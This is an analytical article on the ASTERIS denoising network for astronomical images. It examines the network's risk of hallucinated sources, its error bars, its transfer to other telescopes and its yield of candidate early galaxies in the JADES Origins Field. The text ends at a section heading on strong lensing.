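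To test brightness measurements, the team measured the light at the known position of each of the 50,000 artificial sources. They found no systematic error with ASTERIS, and slightly better precision than co-addition for faint sources. The lack of systematic error is reassuring, because a network that averages over possible explanations could easily make faint sources too dim when most of its training data is blank sky. But the test used isolated points whose positions the team already knew. In a real search, a source near the detection limit is more likely to be found if noise has made it look brighter, so the measured brightness of the faintest detections tends to be too high, as it does in ordinary stacks.

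ASTERIS apparently makes faint sources much easier to detect without making their brightnesses much better known. If it reduced the error on each faint source by as much as it improves detection, the measured brightnesses would scatter about 2.5 times less than with co-addition. Guo describes the reduction in scatter as slight.

### Invented sources, lost sources and error bars

Any denoiser that learns from examples treats a faint spot as a source or as noise depending on which it more closely resembles in the training data. It can turn a chance pattern into a source, which researchers call a hallucination, or smooth a real source away. Guo acknowledges that earlier self-supervised methods can make both errors, even in images that look clean.

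The usual measures of image quality do not detect such errors well. If a program adds a false source to a patch of 128 by 128 pixels, 3σ high in each of ten pixels, the total squared error rises by 90σ². The average over all 16,384 pixels rises by only about 0.005σ², yet an astronomer counting galaxies would have one false galaxy in the count. *CHEM* (2025) therefore introduces a separate measure of hallucination and reports it alongside the mean squared error. Its astronomical test uses networks that remove blur from galaxy images in CANDELS, a survey of more than 250,000 galaxies. Hallucination is probably a greater danger in these networks than in ASTERIS, because removing blur requires restoring detail that the telescope has lost, and ASTERIS does not remove blur.

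Denoisers can also be graded on the sources they find. *AstroSURE* (2026) compares several kinds that need no clean images for training, including Noise2Noise and "blind-spot" networks, which predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours. It scores them by the share of real sources they detect and their rate of false alarms, and explicitly leaves aside precise measurements of brightness and shape. The Tsinghua team's main answer to the worry about hallucination is similar. They designed the frame-by-frame part of the training penalty to suppress false peaks, and they measured completeness and purity on artificial sources, where ASTERIS beat Noise2Noise on both. These results are good evidence about large samples of sources like the artificial ones, which were isolated points in one filter, but weaker evidence about an unusual object or a single detection.

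Error bars are harder to estimate. In an ordinary image, the scatter between circles of blank sky also serves as the error on a source's brightness, because the background noise is much the same under a faint source as beside it. The Tsinghua University team used this method on the denoised images in their search for early galaxies, with 10,000 random circles. But a denoiser flattens the sky where it detects no source. Where there might be one, its output is less certain, and the error can be larger than the scatter in blank areas.

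A source with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in the ordinary stack has an error of about 50% on its brightness. If ASTERIS reduces the scatter in blank sky by a factor of 2.5, the ratio becomes 5 and the apparent error falls to 20%. The team's check found only slightly better precision for faint sources, so the true error may still be close to 50%. The meaning of "5σ" changes too. The usual one in 3.5 million chance that noise alone reaches 5σ assumes the noise follows a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the noise left after ASTERIS does. In the team's test, Noise2Noise improved the 5σ limit but gained only 0.1 magnitudes in completeness, so a better limit doesn't by itself show that a method detects much fainter sources. Guo accepts that the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't fully capture the practical benefit, which is why the team turned to completeness and purity.

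Statistical methods could give more reliable error bars. *Deep and Sparse Denoising Benchmarks for Spectral Data Cubes of High-z Galaxies* (2026), which compares denoisers on simulated and real observations of distant galaxies, recommends several for future work, including programs that estimate their own uncertainty and training penalties for wrong brightnesses and hallucinations where the signal is weak. Another of its suggestions, conformal prediction, would suit ASTERIS well. An astronomer would process 100 sources of known brightness, list the errors from smallest to largest, and use the 91st as the error bar for new sources. For sources of the same kind, that margin would cover the true brightness at least 90% of the time on average. The calibration set could combine artificial sources with real ones whose approximate true brightnesses come from the 168-exposure GLIMPSE stack. The guarantee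 would not hold for sources unlike those in the calibration set, and it could hide worse performance on the faintest sources. The *Science* paper includes no such calibration.

Some of the ASTERIS team have since taken the simpler precaution of finding an object in denoised images but measuring it in the originals. In *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) used ASTERIS to search the GLIMPSE field and found a faint arc next to a bright galaxy. The arc's colours met their criteria for a very distant galaxy only in the denoised images. For the final measurements, they subtracted the neighbouring galaxy's light from the original images, so that the original noise was preserved, and took their error bars from 20,000 random circles on sky near the arc.

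The arc showed up clearly in these measurements, so ASTERIS did not create it. The team may not have needed ASTERIS to find it, since careful subtraction of the neighbour might also have revealed it. Using the denoised image to find a source and the original to measure it avoids most of the problems with error bars. This works only when the source is visible in the original images, which rules out ASTERIS's faintest detections.

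## Does ASTERIS work on telescopes other than Webb?

ASTERIS has worked on one other telescope, Subaru, after the Tsinghua team trained a new model on images from the same Subaru camera. The model trained on Webb images produced false sources when used on Subaru images. The team has not measured how much depth ASTERIS adds to Subaru images. The only future telescope that Tsinghua names will take spectra, and the team has not published any tests of ASTERIS on spectra.

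### The Subaru test

The team used Subaru's Multi-Object Infrared Camera and Spectrograph (MOIRCS) with a filter centred on 2.15 micrometres. The air and the telescope glow at that wavelength, so astronomers take many short exposures, each 3 seconds long in this test, to keep the background from filling the detector's pixels. The atmosphere also blurs every point of light into a disc about 0.7 arcseconds wide, nearly 20 times the width of Webb's blur in the filter the team used for its artificial sources.

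According to the Tsinghua University supplement, the team subtracted the median sky from each exposure, masked the objects that appeared, and repeated the subtraction so that their light would not distort it. The team trained the network on images from 2017 and 2024, taken through three filters between 2.08 and 2.17 micrometres, and tested it on images from February 2025. Splitting the images by date separates training and test data more cleanly than in the main Webb test, where neighbouring detectors took both sets at the same moment. However, the team doesn't report whether the training images also covered the test field. If they did, the network might reproduce some sources from those images rather than detect them in the new ones.

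For the test itself, the team gave ASTERIS eight exposures, or 24 seconds of light, and compared the result with an ordinary stack of 2,088 seconds. They tried two models. The one trained on Webb data reduced the noise but introduced several false sources. The one trained on Subaru data recovered faint sources that also appear in the deep stack, with few false ones. (A caption in the supplement describes both results as coming from the Webb-trained model, which is evidently a slip.)

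The team blames the false sources mainly on the noisier sky and the atmospheric blur. The blur is probably more important, because ASTERIS rescales the noise to the same size in every set of exposures, however bright the sky, but rescaling doesn't change the shapes in the image. A point of light is about one pixel wide in the Webb images, but the atmosphere spreads it over about six pixels in MOIRCS images, where each pixel is about 0.12 arcseconds wide. A bright speck two pixels wide can therefore only be noise in a MOIRCS image, but a network trained only on Webb images, where such a speck could be a galaxy, can't have learned this.

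The Tsinghua University team recommends training a separate model for each instrument, using observations from that instrument. They have published the Subaru images and the trained Subaru model, so other astronomers can repeat the test.

### What the team did not measure

All of Guo's completeness and purity figures come from Webb. For Subaru, Guo doesn't report the gain in magnitudes, count recovered or false sources, or check brightness or blur. The evidence is pictures of one small group of faint sources and a plot of the brightness along a line through them. It shows that retraining can work, but a reader can't tell whether the gain was one magnitude or a third of that.

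The omission is a pity, because the deep Subaru stack offered an unusually good check. It contains 87 times as much exposure as the eight-exposure stack, which ideally makes it 2.4 magnitudes deeper. The deep Webb stack was only 1.65 magnitudes deeper than its counterpart. If ASTERIS gained a full magnitude on Subaru, a source at its new limit would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 in the ordinary eight-exposure stack and about 19 in the deep one. Almost any source that ASTERIS found and the deep stack lacked would be false, so the team could have measured purity on real sky with very little ambiguity.

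They could also have repeated the test with artificial sources by adding points with the right atmospheric blur to sets of eight exposures, running both methods and counting how many points each one found. If all the exposures in the deep stack lasted 3 seconds, there are 696 of them, enough for 87 sets with no exposure in common. The Webb field allowed only 21 such sets.

Conditions in the test were probably also better than in most ground-based observing. Eight 3-second exposures can fit into a few minutes, during which the atmosphere may hardly change. Surveys often combine images from different nights, and the blur on a poor night can be twice as wide as on a good one. If the width doubles, the same light covers four times the area, so the centre of a faint source is a quarter as bright. ASTERIS relies on a source looking much the same in every exposure, and the team hasn't reported how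 it performs when the source's appearance varies more.

### Does the model transfer, or only the method?

Tsinghua University cites the success with Subaru as a demonstration of "cross-platform compatibility". The phrase could mean that a trained model works unchanged on another telescope, or that the same procedure can train a new model for that telescope. The Subaru test supports only the second meaning. A model that transferred unchanged could clean a new camera's images on the first night. With retraining, the observatory must first take at least 16 good exposures of the same field, and preferably of many fields, and then check the new model for false sources.

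Trained models do seem to transfer between observing programmes on NIRCam, Webb's main near-infrared camera. The best evidence comes from Medium Bands, Mega Science, a programme that used 13 filters, five of which appear nowhere in the training data. Most of the filters had only eight exposures, too few for training, so the team kept all of the programme's data for testing. Each exposure lasted about 8.6 minutes, shorter than the roughly 12 to 46 minutes of those in the training data. Tsinghua University reports that the models still worked, but here too the evidence is side-by-side images, without completeness or purity figures.

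Even within NIRCam, ASTERIS needs a separate model for each of the two kinds of detector. The team reports no tests on Webb's mid-infrared instrument, whose detectors are made of a different material, or on Hyper Suprime-Cam, Subaru's wide-field visible-light camera. The claim that ASTERIS works on Subaru therefore applies only to MOIRCS.

NIRCam and MOIRCS also have similar detectors. Both use mercury cadmium telluride, a semiconductor that responds to infrared light, and their electronics read each pixel where it sits. Most cameras for visible light use charge-coupled devices (CCDs), silicon chips that pass the charge from pixel to pixel to an amplifier at the edge. CCDs have different faults. In space, radiation gradually damages the silicon, which then traps some of the passing charge and releases it late, leaving a faint trail behind each source. Shifting the telescope slightly between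 exposures doesn't remove the trail, because it moves with its source. Unless the camera rotates between exposures or astronomers correct the trail beforehand, it would appear in all eight exposures and ASTERIS would keep it as part of the source.

The wavelength range reported in the press extends below what the team tested. The range Xinhua gave in The Star starts at 500 nanometres, but the team's Webb filters run only from F070W, centred on 700 nanometres, to F480M, centred on 4,800. The team used F070W only for testing, so the bluest filter in the training data is the next one, at 900 nanometres. NIRCam detects almost nothing below 600 nanometres, and perhaps someone rounded that limit down to 500.

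Subaru doesn't widen the range of wavelengths tested, because its three filters all fall within Webb's. The team has published no test on real images in the middle of the visible range, where several of the new survey telescopes will do much of their work. The figure of 500 nanometres, which is green light, would lead a reader to assume that ASTERIS has already worked there.

### The four-exposure version

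A survey of a large part of the sky can spend only a short time on each field, so it may not have time for eight exposures through every filter. The Tsinghua University team designed the four-exposure version of ASTERIS for such surveys. On Webb data, it gains 0.7 magnitudes instead of 1.0, which Guo attributes to four exposures containing less information.

The final depths differ by more than those two figures suggest, because a stack of four exposures is about 0.4 magnitudes shallower than a stack of eight. If the team measured each gain against an ordinary stack of the same exposures, the four-exposure network reaches about 0.3 magnitudes deeper than an ordinary stack of eight, and the eight-exposure network reaches 1.0 magnitude deeper. In that case, a survey could halve its exposures, run ASTERIS and still reach slightly deeper than originally planned. Doing so would be rash on present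 evidence, because the extra exposures are also the best way to check what the program finds.

The larger network is the better choice for astronomers who already have eight exposures. When the team averaged eight exposures into four pairs, the smaller network detected fewer real sources than the larger one did with all eight kept separate. The team also ran the smaller network on seven exposures. The most even way to divide seven is three pairs and one single exposure, so one input has half the exposure time of the others. That doesn't fit well with the team's advice to keep the groups similar in depth.

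ASTERIS has no published version for two exposures, although its design allows any even number. The gain would presumably lie between the 0.7 magnitudes of the four-exposure network and the 0.1 that Noise2Noise achieved with a single finished stack.

### What could ASTERIS do for MUST?

MUST, the 6.5-metre telescope due for first light in 2029, will have at least 10,000 optical fibres and a field of view of at least five square degrees, about 25 times the area of the full Moon, according to Tsinghua University. It will stand on Saishiteng Mountain, near Lenghu in Qinghai province. The university's *Design Metrics* lists the site's altitude as 4,200 to 4,500 metres and describes its climate as extremely dry. The project finished a prototype in October 2022, according to the university's list of milestones.

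Before an observation, MUST will position each of its fibres where a chosen galaxy or star will appear. The fibre will carry that object's light to a spectrograph, which will spread it out by wavelength into a thin strip on a detector. The output will be thousands of strips side by side, each from one small spot on the sky, with no picture of the sky between those spots. ASTERIS, as published, uses several pictures of a field to produce a cleaner one, so it can't work directly on MUST's main output.

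ASTERIS could help MUST indirectly, by deepening the images from other telescopes that astronomers need to decide where to put its fibres. MUST would then have more and fainter objects to choose from, though there is already no shortage of them. Tsinghua University's *Establishment of University-level Astronomy Technology Center* points out that the United States, Europe and Japan have large imaging surveys that urgently need matching spectra. With 10,000 fibres over five square degrees, MUST can observe about 2,000 objects per square degree at a time. The Rubin Observatory in Chile expects to image around 20 billion galaxies, or about a million per square degree.

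Fainter targets also need much longer exposures. When the background dominates the noise, the square-root rule applies to spectra as it does to images, so an object one magnitude fainter needs 6.3 times the exposure. A one-hour observation would then take most of a night. The extra objects that ASTERIS reveals would therefore be the hardest for MUST to fit into its observing time.

A better use of ASTERIS would be to select targets more accurately from the objects already known. If, for example, 2,000 of the 10,000 fibres in an average observation land on objects of the wrong type because their colours were uncertain, halving that number would free 1,000 fibres per observation without any change to the telescope. This depends on how accurately astronomers can measure brightness in ASTERIS images, since a colour is a difference between two brightnesses. In the team's test on Webb data, the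 precision for faint sources was only slightly better than with ordinary stacking, so the improvement may be small.

The team could also try to denoise the spectra themselves by treating the strips on the detector as an image, and using several exposures with the same arrangement of fibres in place of several pictures of a field. This would need a newly trained network, and it would be harder than the work on Webb for two reasons. Each strip falls on the same pixels every time, so a detector fault repeats in every exposure and looks like part of the spectrum. The night sky also emits bright, narrow lines, which enter every fibre along with the target's light. ASTERIS would preserve these lines because they are real light, but astronomers need to remove them. Errors in subtracting the lines often limit how well faint spectra can be measured, and these errors can recur from one exposure to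 the next.

A denoiser for MUST may still be possible, but Tsinghua University chose a poor example when it named MUST as a telescope that ASTERIS is "poised" to serve. An imaging telescope would have been a more natural choice.

### Three surveys as tests of the "universal platform"

Three telescopes for large imaging surveys give a better idea of how widely ASTERIS could be used, because each differs from Webb in its own way. Euclid is a European space telescope, Rubin has an 8.4-metre mirror on a mountain in Chile, and Xuntian is a Chinese space telescope that will share an orbit with the Tiangong space station. The Tsinghua team's announcements include no plan to use ASTERIS on any of them.

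| | Euclid | Rubin | Xuntian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Launched July 2023; surveying since February 2024 | First images released June 2025; designed for a ten-year survey | Launch as soon as early 2027 |
| Exposures per field | 4 in the wide survey; many more in deep fields | About 800 over ten years, shared among six filters | Planned: about 2 per filter in the wide survey, 8 in deep fields |
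| Detectors | CCDs for visible light; mercury cadmium telluride for near infrared | CCDs | CCDs in the main survey camera |
| Changes in blur | Small | Large, from night to night | Probably small |
| Data for training | Repeated exposures of deep fields | Early images now; far more as the survey proceeds | Simulations until launch |

Euclid is the easiest case. It observes from space, and its near-infrared detectors are from the same family as NIRCam's. It takes four exposures per field, the number the smaller version of ASTERIS uses. Four are too few for training, which needs separate exposures as targets, but Euclid observes a few deep fields many times. The team could train on those fields and then apply the model to the wide survey, much as it trained on deep Webb programmes and applied the model to a programme with eight exposures per filter.

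The deep fields would also provide a proper test. An astronomer could run ASTERIS on four exposures of a deep field and compare its detections with an ordinary stack of the remaining exposures. Excluding the four test exposures from the stack would avoid the overlap in the Webb comparison. The deep fields cover dozens of square degrees, so they would contain enough sources to measure both purity and completeness, and to see how each varies across the sky.

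Computing time should not be an obstacle. ASTERIS took 18.1 seconds on four graphics processors to clean a Webb image 1,650 pixels on a side. Euclid's visible camera has pixels of 0.1 arcseconds and will cover about 14,000 square degrees, or roughly 6.7 million images of that size. Cleaning them all would take almost four years on four processors, or two weeks on 400. The smaller network should be faster.

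Unlike most surveys, Rubin has far more exposures than ASTERIS can take at once. This is easy to solve by averaging them in eight groups, as the team did with 168 Webb exposures. Grouping could also help with the changing atmosphere. If a filter has 160 exposures, an astronomer could put 20 in each group, with the same mix of good and bad nights, so that all eight averages had nearly the same blur. This seems promising, but it needs a test, and the eight Subaru exposures don't provide one.

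It is less clear that Rubin would gain much. Its finished stacks will be very deep for a ground-based telescope, and on the deepest Webb image the number of extra sources suggested that ASTERIS gained only about 0.4 magnitudes. At such depths many galaxies overlap in Rubin's images, and ASTERIS can't separate them because it doesn't remove blur. Rubin's astronomers also want to find things that change or move, such as exploding stars and asteroids, but ASTERIS is no use for that because it tends to discard whatever appears in only one exposure.

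Xuntian would be a natural choice for a Chinese team. *Introduction To The Chinese Space Station Survey Telescope (CSST)* (Cowing, 2026) describes Xuntian as having five instruments, a large field of view and high image quality. It will take images in several colours as well as slitless spectra. A slitless spectrograph spreads out the light of everything in the field at once, producing an image full of overlapping streaks, so ASTERIS would need separate training for it. Xuntian's ordinary images are the more obvious place to start.

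Even there, the wide survey's two exposures per filter are too few for either published version. The deep fields would suit the eight-exposure network, but training it takes 16 exposures of a field, so Xuntian would have to observe at least a few fields for longer. Scientists have already completed a full simulation of the telescope's observations, according to *China previews how powerful its new Xuntian space telescope will be* (2026). Simulated images would be good for testing ASTERIS, because their makers know which sources are real and can count false detections exactly. But they are a poor substitute for real training data, which is why the team trained ASTERIS on real exposures.

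## What can ASTERIS add to the study of the first galaxies and cosmic origins?

ASTERIS can add fainter objects to the list of candidate early galaxies, and it has already done so in one small field. This is the only one of the four announced uses the team has tried. The team has not published spectra of the new candidates.

"Cosmic origins" here means the first galaxies, about 200 to 500 million years after the Big Bang. No denoiser can reveal the Big Bang itself. The oldest light that reaches us dates from about 380,000 years after it and arrives as microwaves, which Webb's cameras don't detect. Astronomers want to know how early the first galaxies formed, how many there were, and how their light changed the gas around them.

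### Finding galaxies by their missing light

Hydrogen between the galaxies absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths shorter than 0.1216 micrometres, so the spectrum of a very distant galaxy stops abruptly there, at an edge called the Lyman break. For a galaxy at z = 10, this edge reaches us at 1.34 micrometres, between Webb's filters at 1.15 and 1.50. The galaxy is visible at 1.50 micrometres and beyond but not at 1.15, so astronomers call it a dropout.

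The Tsinghua team adapted its selection rules from an earlier search. According to the Tsinghua University supplement, a candidate must be at least 1.3 magnitudes (a factor of 3.3) fainter in the dropout filter than in the next redder wide filter. It must have a signal-to-noise ratio above 2 in every redder wide filter and above 5 in more than half of the redder filters, and it must be undetectable in the bluer filters. Other rules exclude very red objects, whose colour may come from dust. The team then compared each object's brightness in all 14 filters with model galaxies at redshifts from 0.01 to 22.5. For the nearest group of dropouts, they required a probability of more than 50% that the redshift was at least 8. Finally, they inspected the remaining candidates by eye.

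Nearer galaxies can have a similar edge, the Balmer break, at about 0.4 micrometres, where hydrogen in the stars themselves absorbs light. The two edges arrive at the same wavelength if

0.4 × (1 + z of the near galaxy) = 0.1216 × (1 + z of the far galaxy).

A galaxy at z = 10 can therefore be mistaken for one at about z = 2.3. The main difference is that a Lyman break removes nearly all the light on its blue side, while a Balmer break removes only part of it. If the object is faint, the remaining blue light may be lost in the noise, making the two hard to tell apart.

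In an example from Guo, one object had a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 at 0.90 micrometres in the ordinary stack, and the best estimate of its redshift was 9.45. After denoising, the ratio was 4.7 and the estimate fell to 2.08. At z = 9.45, light observed at 0.90 micrometres would have been emitted at 0.086 micrometres, where hydrogen absorbs it, so the object should have been invisible in that filter. The formula above gives a redshift of 2.2 for a nearer galaxy that could be mistaken for one at z = 9.45, which is close to the new estimate.

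ASTERIS can therefore remove false candidates as well as add new ones. But the new redshift is also an estimate. The ratio of 4.7 depends on error bars that come from blank denoised sky and may be too small.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. The Lyman-break method treats missing blue light as evidence of distance, so if ASTERIS smoothed away the faint blue light of a nearby galaxy, the galaxy would look distant. The team added artificial galaxies to the images and repeated the whole selection, but all of those galaxies had redshifts between 7 and 25. The tests therefore show how many distant galaxies the search misses, but not how many galaxies at z = 2 or 3 it wrongly includes.

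### The search of the JADES Origins Field

The JADES Origins Field is part of JADES, one of Webb's largest surveys of distant galaxies, and covers 9.08 square arcminutes, about an eightieth of the area of the full Moon. ASTERIS made the images 0.6 to 0.8 magnitudes deeper, and the team found 162 galaxy candidates.

| Filter in which the galaxy disappears | Approximate redshift | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
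| 1.15 micrometres | 9 to 12 | 125 |
| 1.50 micrometres | 12 to 16 | 33 |
| 2.00 micrometres | 16 to 22.5 | 4 |

This is about three times the number from earlier searches of the field, and 75% of the candidates are new. The faintest have an absolute magnitude of about −16, compared with −17 in those searches. Absolute magnitude is the brightness an object would have at a standard distance of 32.6 light years, so it measures how much light a galaxy emits.

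Guo reports that ASTERIS recovered every galaxy in the field with a redshift confirmed by a spectrum, and every candidate that more than one earlier study had found. This is reassuring about the procedure but is weak evidence for the new candidates, which are much fainter. For the confirmed galaxies, Guo cites *Spectroscopic confirmation of two luminous galaxies at a redshift of 14* (Carniani, Hainline and colleagues, 2024). The brighter of the two, JADES-GS-z14-0, has an absolute magnitude of −20.8 and emits more than 80 times as much light as a galaxy of −16. The Tsinghua list includes a candidate that also has a magnitude of −20.8, with an estimated redshift of 14.32, close to the 14.18 from the spectrum of JADES-GS-z14-0.

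If earlier searches found about 54 candidates, and only a quarter of the 162 in the new list (about 40) were already known, then roughly a dozen earlier candidates are missing. Denoising may have shown that they are nearer galaxies, or ASTERIS may have failed to recover them. The new list also seems to count one object twice, though this does not affect the conclusions. Two of the dropouts at 1.50 micrometres are 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of one pixel, and have redshifts of 12.11 and 12.12.

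A larger concern is that the network trained on many of the exposures it later cleaned. The Tsinghua University supplement lists both of the field's main observing programmes among the training data. Each exposure served sometimes as input and sometimes as target, so the network could in principle have memorised a chance bright spot and reproduced it. This is probably rare with 60,000 pairs of training cubes. The team could check by training a model without those two programmes and repeating the search.

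### Do faint galaxies outnumber predictions?

To compare the candidates with theory, the team calculated a luminosity function, which gives the number of galaxies of each brightness in a given volume of space. They fitted it with a standard curve, the Schechter function. For galaxies well below a characteristic magnitude M*, the number per magnitude is proportional to

10^(−0.4 (M − M*)(α + 1)),

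where M is the absolute magnitude and α is the faint-end slope. Guo reports α = −2.45 ± 0.03 for redshifts of about 9 to 12 and −2.28 ± 0.02 for 12 to 16. With the first slope, galaxies become 3.8 times more numerous with each step of one magnitude fainter, and with the second 3.3 times. Each of those galaxies emits 2.5 times less light, so in both cases the fainter group emits more light in total. This happens whenever α is below −2. It can't continue indefinitely, or the total would be infinite, so at some brightness the numbers must level off or fall.

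Guo concludes that faint galaxies were more common than theoretical models predict. *The z ≳ 9 galaxy UV luminosity function* (2025) had already found a steep slope of about −2.3 at z = 13, using conventional images from JADES, down to an absolute magnitude of about −17. ASTERIS extends that result by roughly one magnitude.

The earlier slope is also a check on the tripled count. If α is −2.3, a search that goes 0.7 magnitudes deeper should find 2.3 times as many galaxies, and one that goes a full magnitude deeper should find 3.3 times as many. Tripling is therefore about the increase expected if most of the new candidates are real.

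The stated errors on the slopes understate the real uncertainty. They leave out the uncertainty in M*, which the team fixed at −20.32, a value from the earlier JADES work, because its own sample contains few bright galaxies. They also leave out errors in the estimated completeness, which averages only about 10% in the faintest bin, so each detection there, real or false, counts as about ten galaxies. If the counts at the faint end were 1.5 times too high relative to the counts two magnitudes brighter, the slope would be off by about 0.2, several times the stated error.

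The faintest bins also contain few objects. In the team's list, only 11 of the 125 candidates in the nearest group are fainter than −16.5, and one is fainter than −16. In the group at redshifts of 12 to 16, four of the 33 are fainter than −17. The comparison with theory is most useful between −17 and −16, and mainly for the nearest group.

Galaxies also cluster, so a small field may contain unusually many or few. The Tsinghua University supplement puts this "cosmic variance" at about 20%, similar to the counting error in a single bin. Cosmic variance can't explain why ASTERIS found more candidates than earlier searches, because those searches covered the same field. It does affect the comparison with theory, but a 20% error would mostly raise or lower the whole curve and hardly change its slope.

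### Why the faint galaxies matter

The hydrogen between galaxies was once neutral. Energetic ultraviolet light then split its atoms into protons and electrons, a process astronomers call reionization, which ended about a billion years after the Big Bang. Young galaxies probably supplied most of the light, but it isn't clear whether a few bright ones or many faint ones contributed more.

The supply of ionizing light depends on three things: how much ultraviolet light the galaxies emit, how much of it is energetic enough to ionize hydrogen, and what fraction escapes them. ASTERIS can help only with the first. If the team's fitted curve for redshifts of 9 to 12 is right, galaxies between magnitudes −17 and −16 emitted about 80% as much ultraviolet light as all the brighter ones combined. For redshifts of 12 to 16, the figure is about 60%. One extra magnitude of depth would therefore reveal a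 large part of the total. But if half of the faint candidates were false, their contribution would also fall by half.

This many faint galaxies could in principle have ionized the hydrogen too early. Under simple assumptions, *The z ≳ 9 galaxy UV luminosity function* finds that reionization could still end at about z = 5.3, as observations suggest, even with a large faint population. The ASTERIS counts are therefore compatible with the observed timing of its end. Much of reionization happened later than the period this search covers, so astronomers would need similar counts at lower redshifts to cover it.

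### How far can the estimated distances be trusted?

Even conventional lists of candidates change a good deal. *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5* contains 2,081 candidates above z = 8 from ordinary stacks, over an area about 50 times larger than the Origins Field. It includes only 8 of 14 candidates above z = 11 that an earlier study had found in the Origins Field. It also includes 62% of an earlier sample, drawn from the wider southern field, whose selection rules the Tsinghua team adapted. Many of the missing candidates now have best redshift estimates below z = 8 or fail a stricter test of the fit, though failing that test doesn't prove that a galaxy is nearby. If the ASTERIS list lost the same share as the southern-field sample, about 60 of its 162 candidates would drop out.

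The stricter test compares the best distant model with the best nearby one using χ², the sum of the squared differences between model and measurement, each divided by the squared error. The JADES team requires χ² to be lower for the distant model by more than 4, which makes the measurements at least e² = 7.4 times as probable under that model. The Tsinghua team required only a probability above 50%. Because χ² depends on the squared errors, underestimating the errors on denoised images by a factor of 1.5 would make every difference in χ² too large by a factor of 2.25.

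Nearby galaxies are also so common that even a low error rate could spoil the sample. *JADES Dark Horse* (D'Eugenio, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of spectra that partly covers the Origins Field. It reports about 350 suitable faint targets per square arcminute in that field with estimated redshifts above 3. That makes about 3,200 over the whole field. If one in a hundred passed the selection by mistake, the sample would contain about 32 false candidates. Noise is a smaller danger, because a random spot would have to appear in the same place in several filters.

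The four candidates above z = 16 are the least secure. Guo shows one in detail, with an estimated redshift of 17.08. The Tsinghua University supplement gives a 90% probability that this candidate's redshift is at least 8. The best alternative it describes is a dwarf galaxy at z = 2.1, with about 25 million times the mass of the Sun and enough dust to dim its visible light nearly 60-fold. Such a galaxy would be unusual, but the 90% figure does not account for how common each kind of object is. If such dwarfs were ten times as common in the images as galaxies at z = 17, the probability of a redshift of at least 8 would fall to just under 50%.

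A third explanation is that the candidate may be a transient, such as an exploding star, that changed between observations. *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5* suggests this for an object it rejects, which lies within 0.04 arcseconds of the candidate's position and is evidently the same one. The JADES team found the object too red for a galaxy at such a distance, and strangely faint at 3.00 and 3.35 micrometres although it was clearly visible at 2.77 and 3.56. A transient could explain this if Webb used the filters on different dates, and most of the data at 3.00 and 3.35 micrometres do come from a separate observing programme. ASTERIS would not detect such a change because it processes each filter separately.

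This is a serious objection to the team's showcase candidate. The other three don't appear among the JADES candidates above z = 14, but they may be too faint to show up in ordinary stacks. The most important filter for them, at 2.00 micrometres, has only 12 exposures, and is one of the two filters with the fewest. Dividing 12 exposures into eight groups gives some inputs twice as much exposure as others, which goes against the team's advice.

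### How faint can a spectrum reach?

A spectrum can show the Lyman break directly, or bright lines whose wavelengths give an exact redshift. It can also rule out a promising candidate. The JADES team cites CEERS-93316, whose colours suggested a redshift of about 16 until a spectrum showed it was 4.9. Strong emission lines had brightened the galaxy in the filters that made it look distant.

Spectra need more light than images because they spread it out. According to *JADES Data Release 4 Paper I* (2025), Webb exposures of up to about 50 hours can detect the continuous spectrum of a galaxy of about magnitude 30. Many of ASTERIS's new candidates are fainter, between magnitudes 31 and 32. By the square-root rule, a galaxy of magnitude 31 would need about 13 days of exposure, and one of magnitude 32 nearly three months. For comparison, *Ionizing Photon Production Efficiencies and Chemical Abundances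 at Cosmic Dawn* (2025) reports that Webb had already observed JADES-GS-z14-0, one of only two galaxies with confirmed redshifts above 14 at the time, for nearly ten days.

Short exposures can fail even on brighter objects. Webb spent about 2.5 hours taking a spectrum of a JADES candidate of about magnitude 29, with an estimated redshift of 15 to 18. The spectrum was consistent with a very distant galaxy and made some nearby alternatives unlikely, but it was too noisy for the JADES team to claim a redshift.

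Emission lines are easier to detect because they concentrate light at a few wavelengths. D'Eugenio and colleagues observed about 850 faint galaxies at once, for 9 to 10 hours in each of two wavelength ranges, and measured about 540 redshifts between 2.5 and 8.9. Some of these galaxies were fainter than magnitude 30. The method depends largely on lines from hydrogen and oxygen in visible light, and the strongest oxygen line moves out of the spectrograph's range at a redshift of about 9.6. The median redshift of ASTERIS's nearest group is 9.51, so this line should be within range, though close to the edge, for about half of the group.

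A useful first test would therefore start with the brighter candidates. At z = 9.5, magnitude 30 corresponds to an absolute magnitude of about −17.4, and 36 of the 125 candidates in the nearest group are at least that bright. The spectrograph's field is slightly larger than the Origins Field, so one long exposure could include many of these 36. D'Eugenio's team was able to include 26 of its 42 high-priority targets, and the same share here would give about 22 spectra. If nearly all of the spectra confirmed the estimated distances, the method would be more credible, although the faintest candidates would remain untested.

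For those, the team could use existing images. A galaxy beyond z = 9 should be undetectable at 0.90 micrometres. Averaging the undenoised images of all 125 candidates in that filter would reach about 2.6 magnitudes deeper than a single image. A clear signal in the average would mean that nearby galaxies had entered the sample. Astronomers could also compare the 162 positions with redshifts from existing spectra, which might rule out some candidates.

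Gravitational lensing can also help confirm faint galaxies by making them bright enough for a spectrum. The arc that Yu and colleagues found with ASTERIS has an estimated redshift of about 10 and an absolute magnitude of −15.8, as faint as the faintest candidates in the Origins Field. Without lensing, it would appear at about magnitude 31.7. The galaxy cluster in front of it magnifies its light about 43 times, with a large uncertainty, which brings it to about magnitude 27.6, well above the brightness needed for a spectrum.

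The arc is unusually bright at 2.00 micrometres, and Yu's team offers two explanations. It may contain stars with almost no elements heavier than helium, perhaps like the first stars, or it may be only one to three million years old, with strong emission lines from hot gas. A Webb spectrum could distinguish between the two, and confirming either would contribute more directly to the study of cosmic origins than adding another candidate to a list.

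## Could ASTERIS help in the study of dark matter and dark energy?

ASTERIS could probably help astronomers find gravitational lenses and count faint early galaxies, both of which can be used to study dark matter. In its published form, it is poorly suited to weak lensing and supernovae, two of the main ways to study dark energy.

CGTN and Xinhua report only that next-generation telescopes are expected to use ASTERIS to study dark matter and dark energy. The team has measured neither. To turn redshifts into distances and volumes in its search for early galaxies, the team assumed that matter, most of it dark, makes up 30% of the universe's energy and dark energy the other 70%, according to the Tsinghua University supplement. The team hasn't explained how ASTERIS would help, so any account of how it might is an inference from what the program does and what each kind of measurement needs.

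### Strong lensing: weighing galaxies with arcs

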